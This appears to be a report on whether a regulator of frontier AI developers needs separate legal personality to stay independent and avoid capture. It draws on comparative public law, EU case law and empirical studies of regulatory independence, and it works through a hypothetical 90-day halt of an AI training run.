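# Can regulators of frontier AI developers be autonomous without separate legal personality? Independence and capture

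## What do independence, capture and legal personality mean for a regulator?

A regulator writes rules for an industry, checks whether firms follow them and penalises those that do not. Safety regulators do this to prevent harm. They license nuclear reactors, certify aircraft and inspect offshore drilling rigs. Governments usually want the industry to grow because growth brings jobs, exports and tax revenue, and firms want to sell what they have spent years building. A safety regulator has to be able to refuse both the government and the firms, sometimes over the same product.

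The same problem arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone who designs a regulator for them has to choose whether to make it a part of the state with no legal existence of its own or to give it separate legal personality, which would let it own property, make contracts, employ staff, and sue and be sued in its own name. How much that choice matters depends on what independence consists of and what a regulator needs protection from.

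### Independence from whom

Three groups have reasons to pressure a safety regulator. Ministers may want to overrule a decision that is unpopular or expensive. A promoting agency (a ministry or agency whose task is to expand the industry or technology) may want decisions to favor the industry as a matter of policy. The regulated firms have money at stake in nearly every ruling.

A regulator can be independent of one group but not of another. *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank Brookings after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, compared the American and Japanese nuclear regulators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had no part in promoting nuclear power, but one of its commissioners voted on a matter that benefited three nuclear companies while he was negotiating a job with two of them. Such cases were isolated, but the Commission's separation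 from promotion had not made this commissioner independent of the firms. The movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates is known as the revolving door.

Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, consider only a regulator's relationships with politicians and with firms, and argue that the two are linked. A regulator cannot serve both, so one that depends heavily on politicians should be fairly free of the industry. This holds only if politicians and industry want different things. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency sat inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power at home and abroad and had close ties to the operators. The ministry and the operators wanted much the same thing. Agencies that promote an industry need a separate category because a regulator inside one can lose its independence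 from ministers and from firms at once.

### On paper and in practice

Formal independence is the protection from interference that a regulator's founding law gives it. De facto independence is the extent to which the regulator decides without interference in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti divide de facto independence into the regulator's forming its own view of what should happen and its ability to act on that view without outside restriction. Outside restriction is easier to expose than the loss of an independent view, because a minister who overrules an order to shut a plant leaves at least a letter that somebody may leak, whereas nobody needs to overrule a regulator that has come to see the plant exactly as its operator does.

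Points of control are the means by which others can steer a regulator: appointment, removal, directions, money, staff, access to information, publication and litigation. *Institutional Arrangements*, from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online reference work for regulators, identifies appointment, removal and financing as the ones that affect a regulator's freedom from short-term politics. A common legal safeguard is for-cause removal protection, which lets a government dismiss the head of an agency only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty.

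Funding is often less secure. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016), a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development of 48 regulators in 26 countries, found that 88 per cent received their budgets one year at a time. In most cases the executive branch also appointed the head. A legally independent regulator may therefore still depend on the government for its next budget and its next head. Conversely, later OECD work on sectors such as energy and railways found that regulators with the legal status of "ministerial" bodies can have real safeguards. Gilardi and Maggetti go further and conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for de facto independence, but the statistical evidence for this claim has problems.

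### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. The Chicago economist George Stigler helped make the idea famous, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase in his best-known article on it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler claimed that, as a rule, industries acquire their own regulation and it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He thought exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, were rare.

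Stigler's reasoning starts from the state's power to coerce people, which firms lack. He argued that an industry with enough political influence will ask the state for subsidies, limits on new rivals, measures against substitute products or help in fixing prices. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the American airline regulator, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since 1938.

One of his statistical exhibits was the weight limits that American states imposed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, above all where rail hauls were short and trucks could compete with them. Stigler fitted an equation of this form:

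weight limit = a + b × (trucks on farms) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of good roads)

States allowed heavier trucks where farmers had more trucks, rail hauls were longer and roads were better. Stigler's equation accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He described all three factors as significant, but the six-wheel estimate for road quality was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The equation is also odd evidence for his thesis, because one of his three explanations for the rules, road quality, represents the public's interest in keeping heavy trucks from breaking up its highways.

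An essay in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, puts overclaiming first among the article's five weaknesses and blames the words "as a rule". The inference is a bigger problem. Stigler held that researchers should deduce the purpose of a regulation from its actual effects, which means looking at who gained. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject this as far too casual. Almost any regulation moves income around, so a search for winners will nearly always find some. They ask anyone who alleges capture to provide:

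- a model of the public interest, stated clearly enough that someone could show it to be wrong;
- evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- evidence that the industry acted with intent to bring this about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

This test is demanding, because an industry may also gain when officials make a mistake, when policy drifts, or when a rule that serves the public happens to suit the firms, and none of these is capture. Carpenter and Moss illustrate the usual standard of proof with a letter of 1892, in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the Interstate Commerce Commission would take the railways' view more as it grew older. The letter shows only what one interested observer expected, yet scholars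 have quoted it ever since as proof that the railways captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss regard the Civil Aeronautics Board as the American case that comes closest to passing the test, but they find too little evidence of what the airlines did and intended. They accept that the test may miss some real capture, but think that finding capture where there is none is currently the more common mistake.

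The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter has since suggested, also in ProMarket, that researchers can look for it in statutes. This works fairly well for safety regulation when the founding law states a duty to protect people. Where no statute sets such a duty, anyone who alleges capture must first argue for a standard of safety.

Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the legislature abolished the regulation or replaced the whole regime. Corrosive capture, their term for firms getting rules or enforcement weakened, matters most for safety. Stigler wrote mainly about incumbents who wanted more regulation to keep rivals out, not firms that wanted less, such as a reactor operator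 seeking fewer inspections.

Many regulatory failures involve no capture. Brookings separates capture from lack of resources and from mismanagement or poor technical expertise, though it notes that real failures often combine them. Any of these can lead to the same missed inspection, but the remedies differ. A bigger budget, for example, does little for a regulator that already sees things as the industry does. In Japanese nuclear regulation, Brookings found outdated risk assessment, with earthquake and tsunami estimates that relied on the modern historical record. It also found signs of industry influence: 11 of the 19 members of a government panel convened in 2005 to revise nuclear standards came from the industry. It found no sign that the regulator was short of resources.

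Britain's Financial Services Authority is harder to classify. It had more than 2,500 staff and was independent of its ministry both formally and in practice, yet critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for the failure to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Gilardi and Maggetti identify unclear objectives as one structural weakness. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, calling this capture requires evidence of what the banks did to bring about that approach.

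### Legal personality and the range of legal forms

A regulator with separate legal personality signs leases and employment contracts and goes to court in its own name, while one without it acts legally as part of the state. Legal personality does not determine who appoints the regulator's head or who can overrule the regulator.

Scholars of public administration nonetheless give legal form a good deal of weight. De Vadder, van Thiel and Verhoest (2021), in *Agencification in public administration*, sort semi-autonomous agencies into three types, mostly by their formal legal features. For a regulator the options run from the inside of a ministry to the private sector:

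| Legal form | Separate legal personality? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of a ministry | No | Japan's nuclear safety agency at the time of Fukushima |
| Executive agency | No | Britain's Met Office (a weather service, not a regulator) |
| Independent authority inside the state | No | France's banking and insurance supervisor |
| Statutory corporation (a legal person that a statute creates) | Yes | Britain's Environment Agency |
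| Private self-regulatory organisation | Yes, as a private body | The US Financial Industry Regulatory Authority |

British practice roughly ranks types of public body by their freedom from ministers. The Cabinet Office's *Public Bodies Handbook* tells departments to classify a body by how much freedom from ministerial control it needs to do its job. An executive agency has its own managers but, as the government's guidance page *Public bodies* puts it, "legally remains a part of" its department. A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, usually has its own legal personality, but ministers still normally choose most of its board by appointing the chair and non-executive members.

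In French law, a public body can be independent without being a separate legal person. Gentot (1994), in *Les autorités administratives indépendantes*, recalls that the state had until recently given public bodies autonomous powers by making them separate legal persons, and that independence for a body inside the administration seemed indefensible in both logic and law. France nevertheless created such bodies, called independent administrative authorities. The Association Henri Capitant (2022), a French association of jurists, describes them as bodies that lack legal personality and act in the name of the state, but can make rules, decide individual cases and supervise a sector. No minister has hierarchical authority over them.

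Both models exist in French finance. According to Dalloz Actu Étudiant, a legal publisher's site for students, the financial markets regulator had legal personality before a 2017 reform, while the banking and insurance supervisor was an independent administrative authority. Legal personality is nevertheless the norm among French agencies, broadly defined. Vauchez (2022) cites an official 2010 count of 1,244 agencies, of which 1,101 had legal personality.

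A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, run partly by an industry, that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision. *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (Washington, 2025) describes such organisations as both private nonprofits and governmental deputies. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), for example, regulates more than 3,300 American securities firms under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *Securities Regulation* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. Of the forms in the table, the self-regulatory organisation is legally the furthest from the government and is also the closest to the industry.

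### The democratic objection

An independent regulator is open to the objection that it is undemocratic, because its decisions bind people who did not elect it and cannot vote it out. Gilardi and Maggetti observe that as such bodies spread, more and more of people's lives are shaped by institutions that elected officials do not directly control. The objection is especially strong against a safety regulator. If a government won an election on a promise to build reactors, it is fair to ask why an appointed official should be able to stop one.

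Defenders of independence usually reply that a regulator can be free of ministers and still answer to parliament and the courts. Parliament writes the regulator's founding law and can amend it, and judges can strike down decisions that go beyond it. The Association Henri Capitant calls the French authorities' independence only relative, partly because the courts review what they do. In Britain, a minister remains responsible to Parliament for each non-departmental public body. Regulators also explain themselves to the public, though not consistently. According to The Regulatory Review's *Building Independent and Accountable Regulators* (2022), most independent regulators publish draft decisions and respond to comments, but only 54 per cent publish information on whether they comply with their own legal obligations.

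The reply has a drawback, because a parliament that can question a regulator and cut its budget can also pressure it. But weakening parliament's control is also risky, because it may make the regulator easier for the industry to influence. Carpenter and Moss suggest that corrosive capture often happens inside agencies that have become more independent of the legislature and less faithful to their statutory duties.

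Private regulators are the hardest to defend on accountability. Peirce, writing as a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argues that FINRA is not accountable to the public, Congress, the president or the courts. That is a little too strong, since the SEC oversees FINRA's operations and the Dodd-Frank Act requires the GAO to report to Congress on that oversight every three years. Congress can therefore see what FINRA does, but indirectly, through the GAO's review of the SEC's oversight.

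## What does separate legal personality change, and what does it leave unchanged?

Separate legal personality gives a regulator practical benefits, but a legislature can give most of them by statute to a body that remains legally part of the state.

### What a regulator gains

A legal person can own its building and keep its own bank balance, whereas a ministry unit spends money that belongs to the state. But a unit can have its own finances without being a separate legal entity. Britain's trading funds, for example, let part of a department fund itself from its own revenue, outside the usual process by which Parliament votes money to departments. The Cabinet Office no longer allows them for new executive agencies. A legal person also does not always keep the money it collects, since a levy on an industry may go to the Treasury.

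Legal personality probably makes more practical difference to staffing. British non-departmental public bodies normally hire their own employees, while executive agencies use civil servants. NHS England, the statutory corporation that oversees the English health service, paid its managers more than the health department paid their counterparts. *‘Active government’ or more Whitehall chaos?* (London Loves Business) reports that a plan to move NHS England's staff into the civil service fell through because of this pay gap, and that ministers set up another public body so that staff could keep their contracts. A regulator that has to recruit engineers from frontier AI developers would want similar freedom over pay.

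French law gives some of this freedom to bodies without personality. *Revue de Droit n°10* (2022), published by the Association Henri Capitant, cites a law of 11 June 1983 that allowed exceptions to the state's recruitment rules for specialised state institutions whose statutes guaranteed their freedom to carry out their task. In 2016 the French government persuaded legislators to drop a proposed common pay scale for independent authorities, with or without personality. It argued in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement No CL139* (2016) that a single scale could hardly reflect the range of specialists the authorities needed. Personality could also be a disadvantage for staff. Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale pointed out that civil service law covered the staff of authorities without personality, but left the staff of authorities with it unsure of their rights and duties.

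Separate legal personality matters less for contracts. A British minister can sign for a unit of the ministry, and American agencies contract in the name of the United States. The practical problem is delay, so a regulator that wants an outside laboratory to test a model this week needs authority to spend money and sign contracts without asking the ministry. A statute or an internal delegation can grant that authority, but the minister can withdraw a delegation.

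A regulator's autonomy in court depends on who instructs its lawyers. The US Justice Department conducts litigation for federal agencies unless Congress provides otherwise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is not a corporation, but Congress has authorized it to bring many civil cases through its own lawyers. Separate legal personality helps more when a regulator wants to sue its own government, because a unit of the state ordinarily cannot sue the state, though there are exceptions. In *United States v. ICC* (1949), the Supreme Court let the federal government challenge an order of its own Interstate Commerce Commission.

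Separate legal personality can expose a regulator to liability it might prefer to avoid. In 2005, France's Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, said that an authority with personality should normally pay for its own faults, with the state liable only if the authority cannot pay. Britain limits this risk by statute. The Financial Conduct Authority, a company, is immune from damages claims over its regulatory work unless it acts in bad faith or breaches human rights law. Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, people must bring most negligence claims against the United States rather than the agency, even if Congress has otherwise allowed them to sue the agency in its own name.

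Personality also helps a regulator outlast the ministry above it. When a government merges two ministries, a separate legal person keeps its property and contracts. A statutory basis gives stronger protection. Under France's *LOI organique no 2017-54 du 20 janvier 2017*, only parliament can create an independent authority, with or without legal personality. *Hundreds of Quangos to be Examined for Potential Closure*, from Business News Wales, reports the British government's complaint that the difficulty of amending individual statutes had hampered earlier reforms of public bodies.

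A determined parliamentary majority can overcome that difficulty. A bill to abolish NHS England had reached the House of Lords by mid-November 2026, according to the law firm Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). The same bill would merge the body that investigates patient safety failures into the health regulator (The King's Fund, *Explaining the Health Bill (NHS Modernisation Bill 2026)*).

### What personality leaves alone

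The table shows what personality changes at each point of control.

| Point of control | How a government can use it | What personality changes | What protects the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose a sympathetic head | Nothing | Fixed terms, outside nominations, parliamentary hearings |
| Removal | Dismiss the head, or threaten to | Nothing | For-cause removal protection |
| Directions | Overrule or steer decisions | The minister usually needs a legal power to give orders | A ban on instructions |
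| Money | Cut or delay the budget | The regulator can hold funds, but still has to get them | Fees it may keep, budgets for several years |
| Staff | Lend, withdraw or promote officials | The regulator can be the employer | Its own power to hire |
| Access to information | Demand files and drafts, or withhold the state's own information | Little | Limits on ministers' demands, powers to obtain evidence |
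| Publication | Delay or edit a report | Little | A duty to publish without clearance |
| Litigation | Drop, settle or concede a case | The regulator can be the party | Its own lawyers and a right to appear |

A minister can choose the chair of a corporation as easily as the head of a unit, and can dismiss either at will unless the law restricts dismissal. According to Cabinet Office guidance, Britain's national statisticians decide whether the government controls an organisation by looking at indicators such as the power to appoint its leaders or veto appointments, conditions on its funding, and a general right to control its daily running. They do not rely on incorporation. In the same guidance, the Cabinet Office describes statutory corporations and royal charter bodies as "merely means of incorporating an organisation".

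Separate legal personality does change a minister's default power to give directions. A minister can give orders down the hierarchy of a ministry, but normally needs a legal power to direct a separate legal person. Legislators often grant one. The Environment Act 1995 lets ministers give the Environment Agency, a statutory corporation, general or specific directions about its functions. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 also lets ministers direct the Health and Safety Executive, but not on enforcement in a particular case. The Environment Agency lacks that protection, although both regulators are corporations. Ministerial control goes further still for Britain's Special Health Authorities, whose activities the health secretary controls even though they are corporations with their own boards.

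City AM's *Ministers to be handed ‘statutory powers’ to steer regulator’s growth agenda* describes a planned British bill that would let ministers give regulators strategic steers on economic growth. The government named the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive as examples of such regulators. A steer on growth is milder than an order to approve a plant, and the government says that regulators' core functions would remain intact. But it would still introduce the aim of promoting growth into safety bodies that already have separate legal personality.

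Incorporation gives a regulator less financial independence than the word "corporation" suggests, because having its own bank account doesn't guarantee funding. Many incorporated public bodies also depend on their sponsoring ministry for routine administration. In April 2026 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted in *Consider merging small govt bodies to achieve better value for taxpayer money* that small public bodies often rely on their departments or other organisations for shared corporate services, and that the government expects them to move to shared centres for payroll and personnel work. Sharing a payroll system is hardly capture, but relying on the ministry for recruitment could be more serious if a regulator needed specialists quickly.

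### The legal categories compared

Britain's three main categories of public body differ more in their funding and staffing than in legal personality. An executive agency's funding is part of its department's budget. A non-departmental public body, such as the Health and Safety Executive, is usually a legal person but typically receives a grant from its department's budget. A non-ministerial department, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, also usually has legal personality, according to the Cabinet Office. Its staff are civil servants, which ties it more closely to the state, but Parliament usually votes its money directly. Its budget can therefore be better protected from a ministry than a non-departmental public body's, even though it looks more like a ministry itself. Ministers usually appoint the boards of both non-departmental public bodies and non-ministerial departments.

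French law treats independence and legal personality separately. The law of 20 January 2017, whose final text is the Sénat's *Proposition de loi portant statut général des autorités administratives indépendantes* (2017), gave independent authorities common rules. Independent public authorities have legal personality and independent administrative authorities do not, but the law bars members of both from seeking or taking instructions. Parliament chooses the category for each authority. France has used the category without legal personality for its nuclear safety regulator, while Britain uses a statutory corporation.

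American independent commissions, including the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are parts of the federal government. Their freedom from the president has rested on features such as fixed terms, limits on how many members may belong to one party, and for-cause removal protection. By contrast, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits and supervises banks, is a corporation that can sue and be sued. The FTC's statute restricts the president's power to remove commissioners, although the Supreme Court decides whether such a restriction is constitutional. The FDIC's statute has no equivalent clause for its board. The two statutes are fairly direct evidence that Congress can grant corporate powers and protection from dismissal separately.

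The EU's AI Office is a service of the European Commission, so it acts in the Commission's name and under its political leadership. A decentralised agency, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has its own legal personality, director and management board. But member states and the Commission sit on the board, and the Commission proposes candidates for director.

Separate legal personality can also limit an EU agency's powers. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that a European institution could not delegate wide discretionary powers to separate bodies. The Court has since been more permissive, and in 2014 it upheld the EU securities markets agency's power to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) in emergencies, because the legislation set precise conditions. A power to stop AI training whenever an agency saw fit would be harder to defend than one limited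 by listed criteria.

### How much separation does EU law demand?

The EU's 1995 data protection directive required national supervisory authorities to act with "complete independence". In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the authorities that policed private firms' use of personal data in the German states. All were subject to "state scrutiny", which in principle allowed a state government to influence, or cancel and replace, their decisions. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from the supervised firms, and that scrutiny was how the administration checked that its own actions were lawful.

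The Court disagreed. It held that the authorities had to be free of direct and indirect influence from the state as well as from the firms. A government might have its own interest in a case because it was a partner in a public-private project, wanted access to a database for taxation or policing, or favoured companies that mattered to the local economy.

For the judges, the mere risk of political influence was enough, without proof that any of this had happened. An authority might engage in what they called "prior compliance", adjusting its decisions in advance to what the scrutinising officials were likely to want. *The Independence Illusion*, an essay from the Society for Computers and Law, sides instead with the Court's Advocate General, an independent adviser, who thought the Commission had to show that oversight actually hindered the authorities. The essay is right that the judgment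 is no evidence of how German regulators behaved. But the Court's approach is a sensible basis for designing a regulator, because prior compliance leaves very little evidence.

The Court accepted that parliament or the government could choose the authorities' managers, that the legislature could define their powers and require reports, and that courts could review their decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS 2010), which oversees the EU's own institutions, took the ruling to mean that an authority must not be part of government. That reading is broader than the judgment, which describes authorities outside the normal administrative hierarchy. This concerns who can give them orders, and the judgment does not require them to be separate legal persons.

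Austria's data protection commission was a harder case, because it was embedded in the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. By law its six members were free from instructions. In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court held that this was essential but insufficient, and objected to three arrangements:

- The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official. His superior could supervise him and influence his promotion.
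- The commission's office consisted of Chancellery officials under Chancellery supervision, although the commission was supposed to supervise the Chancellery. The members could work part-time and relied heavily on these staff.
- The Chancellor had an unconditional right to know about every aspect of the commission's work at any time.

Austria replied that the commission's own internal rules gave the managing post to a federal official. The Court rejected this argument because the official's superior had the same power over him whoever had chosen him. But the Court accepted that the commission did not need a separate budget and could come under a ministry's, provided that the allocation of staff and equipment did not compromise its independence.

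The judgment never mentions legal personality. Austria could have met all three objections by freeing the managing member from outside supervision, giving the commission authority over its staff and limiting the Chancellor's right to information. Turning the commission into a corporation would not have met any of the objections if the officials, supervision and reporting duty had stayed the same.

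EU energy and telecoms laws require regulators to be "legally distinct", which sounds closer to a requirement of separate legal personality. The 2019 electricity directive requires the regulator to be legally distinct and functionally independent from other public and private bodies, including ministries. It also requires a separate budget allocation, fixed terms for top managers and limits on their removal. The 2018 telecoms code requires regulators to be legally distinct from companies that provide networks, equipment or services, and has separate rules to limit instructions from government.

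In practice, "legally distinct" has not meant a separate legal person. France's energy and telecoms regulators are both independent administrative authorities without legal personality. Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates both sectors, is a federal authority that also lacks it. In the case Germany lost at the Court of Justice in 2021, the Commission's complaint about the agency's independence was that the federal government could issue binding rules on matters that EU law reserved for the regulator, such as how to calculate network tariffs. The Commission did not complain about the agency's lack of personality.

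### A 90-day halt to a training run

Suppose a statute allows a regulator to halt the training of an AI model for 90 days if it finds a serious safety risk. The regulator issues such an order against a frontier AI developer. The developer objects, and so does a minister who has promised that the country will lead in AI. Who could block the order depends partly on the regulator's legal form:

| Attempt to block the order | Ministry unit | Independent authority without personality | Statutory corporation |
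|---|---|---|---|
| The minister cancels it | Yes | No, if the law bans instructions | Only if the law gives a power to direct individual cases |
| The minister removes the person who signed it | Usually, at least by moving them to another post | No, if members have removal protection | Depends on the removal clause |
| The ministry withdraws staff | Yes | Yes, if the staff are on loan | Not if they are the regulator's own employees |
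| The government concedes the developer's lawsuit | Yes | Yes, unless the authority controls its own litigation | Normally no |
| A court suspends it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ministry unit is the easiest to stop. In British law, an official's decision generally counts as the minister's own, so the minister could refuse to approve the halt. If the developer had called the minister while the order was being drafted, the public might never learn that the unit had wanted to issue it.

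An independent authority without separate legal personality can resist government pressure if its statute bans instructions, protects its members from dismissal and gives it control of its staff and lawyers. Control of its lawyers matters because, if a developer sues and the justice ministry runs the defence, the government can concede the case without instructing the regulator. A clause allowing the authority to defend its own decisions in court prevents this.

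The statutory corporation has its own employees and normally appears in court for itself. But a minister with a direction power like the one over the Environment Agency might lawfully tell it to lift the halt. The corporation also faces a financial risk that the other two mostly avoid. If the halt costs the developer $3 million a day, the full 90 days would cost $270 million. Where the law allows damages for an unlawful order, a claim of that size could exceed the regulator's annual budget, and the threat alone might make it hesitate. A state guarantee or statutory immunity would reduce this risk.

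Judges can suspend the order in all three cases. Since a full trial could easily last longer than 90 days, the early hearing on whether to suspend the halt might decide the matter. The regulator would need its evidence about the model ready on the day it issued the order.

The minister's slower methods are unlikely to affect this halt, because the minister may have to wait until next year to cut the regulator's budget and until the chair's term ends to appoint a new one. These methods matter more before the next order, when the chair is hoping for another term and the regulator is waiting to hear its next budget.

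## Do regulators with stronger legal independence behave more independently?

Stronger legal protection probably makes regulators somewhat more independent in practice, but the measured effect is modest and fragile. The evidence is also incomplete for this report's question, because the two indices that most of the studies below use contain no question about legal personality.

### Turning a statute into a score

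To compare regulators, political scientists convert their founding laws into numbers. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, scored 106 regulators in 17 West European countries and seven sectors on 21 questions. Each answer earns between 0 and 1. A head with a term of more than eight years earns 1, for example, and a head with no fixed term earns 0. Gilardi averages the answers within five dimensions and then averages the five results:

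formal independence = (head + board + relations with government and parliament + finances and organisation + powers) / 5

Take an invented regulator with these provisions:

| Dimension | Provisions and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Five-year term (0.60); cabinet appoints (0.25); dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy (0.67); no other government office (1); one renewal (0.50); no formal requirement to be independent (0) | 0.50 |
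| Board | Four-year terms (0.40); one minister appoints (0); law silent on dismissal (0.33); other office only with permission (0.50); unlimited renewals (0); no formal requirement to be independent (0) | 0.21 |
| Relations with government and parliament | Law states its independence (1); annual report to government for information (0.67); the same to parliament (0.67); only a court can overturn its decisions (1) | 0.84 |
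| Finances and organisation | Money from fees and government (0.50); shared control of the budget (0.33); own control of internal organisation (1); shared control of staffing (0.50) | 0.58 |
| Powers | Shares them with the government (0.25) | 0.25 |

This regulator's score is 0.48, a little above the average of 0.41 in Gilardi's sample. If parliament turned it into a corporation and changed nothing else, the score would stay the same, because none of the 21 questions concerns legal personality.

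If Gilardi had included legal personality as a fifth question under finances and organisation, the regulator would score 0.49 with it and 0.45 without it. If legal personality were instead a sixth dimension, the scores would be 0.56 and 0.40, a gap about four times as wide. The regulator is the same in both cases, so the apparent importance of personality would depend entirely on where the researcher put the question.

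The existing questions have the same problem. The single question about powers accounts for a fifth of the total score, while the rules on dismissing the head account for about 3 per cent. The index does separate ministries from other regulators, and about a fifth of the cases scored 0 because a ministry regulated the sector directly. But it gives a statutory corporation and an independent authority inside the state the same score if their other rules match.

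### Protections that come as a package

Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, objected to these arbitrary weights and estimated new ones from data on 175 regulators around the world. They borrowed a model from educational testing. An examiner can't observe a pupil's ability directly, but can infer it from the answers, and a good question separates strong pupils from weak ones. In Hanretty and Koop's version the regulator takes the place of the pupil, each legal provision is a question, and formal independence is the hidden ability, or latent trait:

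x = α + βθ + error

Here θ is the regulator's formal independence, α reflects how readily regulators in general obtain a given protection, and the weight β measures how closely that protection tracks θ. Each time x rises past a threshold, the regulator moves into a higher answer category, such as a six-year term instead of a five-year one. The model also estimates the thresholds, so the step from five years to six need not equal the step from four to five.

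Four items had a β that was negative or close to zero: who appoints the head, who appoints the board, what the regulator must report to the legislature, and whether it has exclusive powers. Hanretty and Koop dropped all four, including the item on powers, which made up a fifth of Gilardi's score. They had doubted the appointment items from the start. Gilardi gives 0.50 to a head chosen by parliament and 0 to one chosen by a single minister, but a parliament with a government majority may well choose the same person the minister would.

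Appointments may still matter. The model identifies which protections tend to occur together in statutes, so a protection that legislators granted more or less at random would drop out of the index even if it were the one that kept ministers from interfering. Hanretty and Koop suggest that the method of appointment may be related to independence in practice.

The same caution applies to money and staff, where legal personality gives a regulator some practical advantages. The source of funding and control over personnel each have a weight of only 0.13, against 1.06 for whether the head can serve another term. These low weights mean that the two items reveal little about the rest of the statute, though money and staff may still be important. Hanretty and Koop mention legal status as one place where politicians' wishes for a regulator show, but they have no item for it.

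### Sixteen regulators, then 87

Maggetti (2007) claims in *De facto independence after delegation* that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for de facto independence. He compared 16 West European regulators, judging their independence from politicians by indicators such as partisan nominations, the frequency of contacts and politicians' influence on the budget.

Maggetti used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each regulator a degree of membership between 0 and 1 in categories such as "formally independent" and "independent in practice". Formal independence is necessary for independence in practice if no regulator scores higher in practice than on paper, and sufficient if none scores lower. It was not necessary, because Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent than their statutes suggested, and it was not sufficient, because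 Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less independent than theirs suggested.

Formal independence may still increase de facto independence on average, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Legislators need to know whether it does, and 16 cases are too few to tell. Gilardi and Maggetti's linear regression on these regulators gave a slope of 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence explained 5 per cent of the variation. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slope, roughly −0.55 to 1.29, is compatible both with no relationship and with de facto independence rising one for one with formal independence.

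A larger test came from Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, who traced the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 West European countries. They used two proxies for political interference:

- **Turnover** is 1 divided by the average number of years a chief executive serves. If chiefs last five years on average, turnover is 0.2.
- **Vulnerability** is the share of changes of government after which the regulator gets a new chief within six months. If this happens after two changes out of eight, vulnerability is 0.25.

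Hanretty and Koop combined the two into a single measure, on which a higher score means more independence. They then adjusted for the rule of law and for the number of veto players, meaning parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs before it can act. After these adjustments, regulators with stronger formal independence were more independent in practice, by a statistically significant margin.

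Formal independence had a modest effect on actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation in the former raised the latter by about 0.2, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. An equivalent improvement in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, raised actual independence by more than twice as much. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for the Greek financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator the third-highest level of formal independence in the sample.

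Even this modest effect depends on the adjustments, without which the correlation between formal and actual independence is only 0.03. Countries with a weaker rule of law may write stronger guarantees to compensate, which would hide a real benefit in the raw figures. But anyone who relies on the result has to trust the adjustments. The effect also narrowly lost statistical significance when Hanretty and Koop counted new chiefs within nine or 12 months of a change of government instead of six.

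Turnover is also an ambiguous sign of interference. A chief executive may last for decades because ministers respect the regulator or because the chief never annoys them. The "prior compliance" that worried the Court of Justice would count as independence in these figures. Hanretty and Koop therefore examined the 26 chiefs who had served at least 12 years. Eighteen had worked at regulators that never changed their chief soon after a change of government, and the biographies of the other eight did not suggest subservience. This is reassuring, but biographies offer little evidence about decisions a regulator quietly avoided.

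The individual cases are more informative than the averages. Governments seldom dismissed the head of an agency. Far more often they declined to reappoint one, as Portugal's government did with Abel Mateus, the chairman of the competition authority, after he clashed with ministers over action against former state-owned utilities. A director of Denmark's environment agency resigned two years into a new government that he believed wanted to deprive environmental work of funds. A rule against dismissal would not have helped in either case. A single non-renewable term would at least have removed the pressure that comes from the prospect of reappointment.

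### Appointing allies

Protection from dismissal may also give ministers a stronger reason to choose the right person in the first place. Ennser-Jedenastik (2015), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, gathered biographies of senior people appointed to regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. He looked for ties to a governing party, such as having held office, stood for election or worked as an aide. He measured formal independence using the parts of Gilardi's index that concern heads and board members.

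Among the fifth of appointees whose regulators had the weakest protection, 14 per cent had ties to a governing party, compared with about 20 per cent in the middle of the range and 35 per cent where protection was strongest. The pattern held in a statistical analysis of 684 appointees at 92 regulators that controlled for country, staff numbers and the regulator's age. For an otherwise typical appointee, the predicted probability of government ties rose from 3 per cent under the weakest protection to 26 per cent under the strongest.

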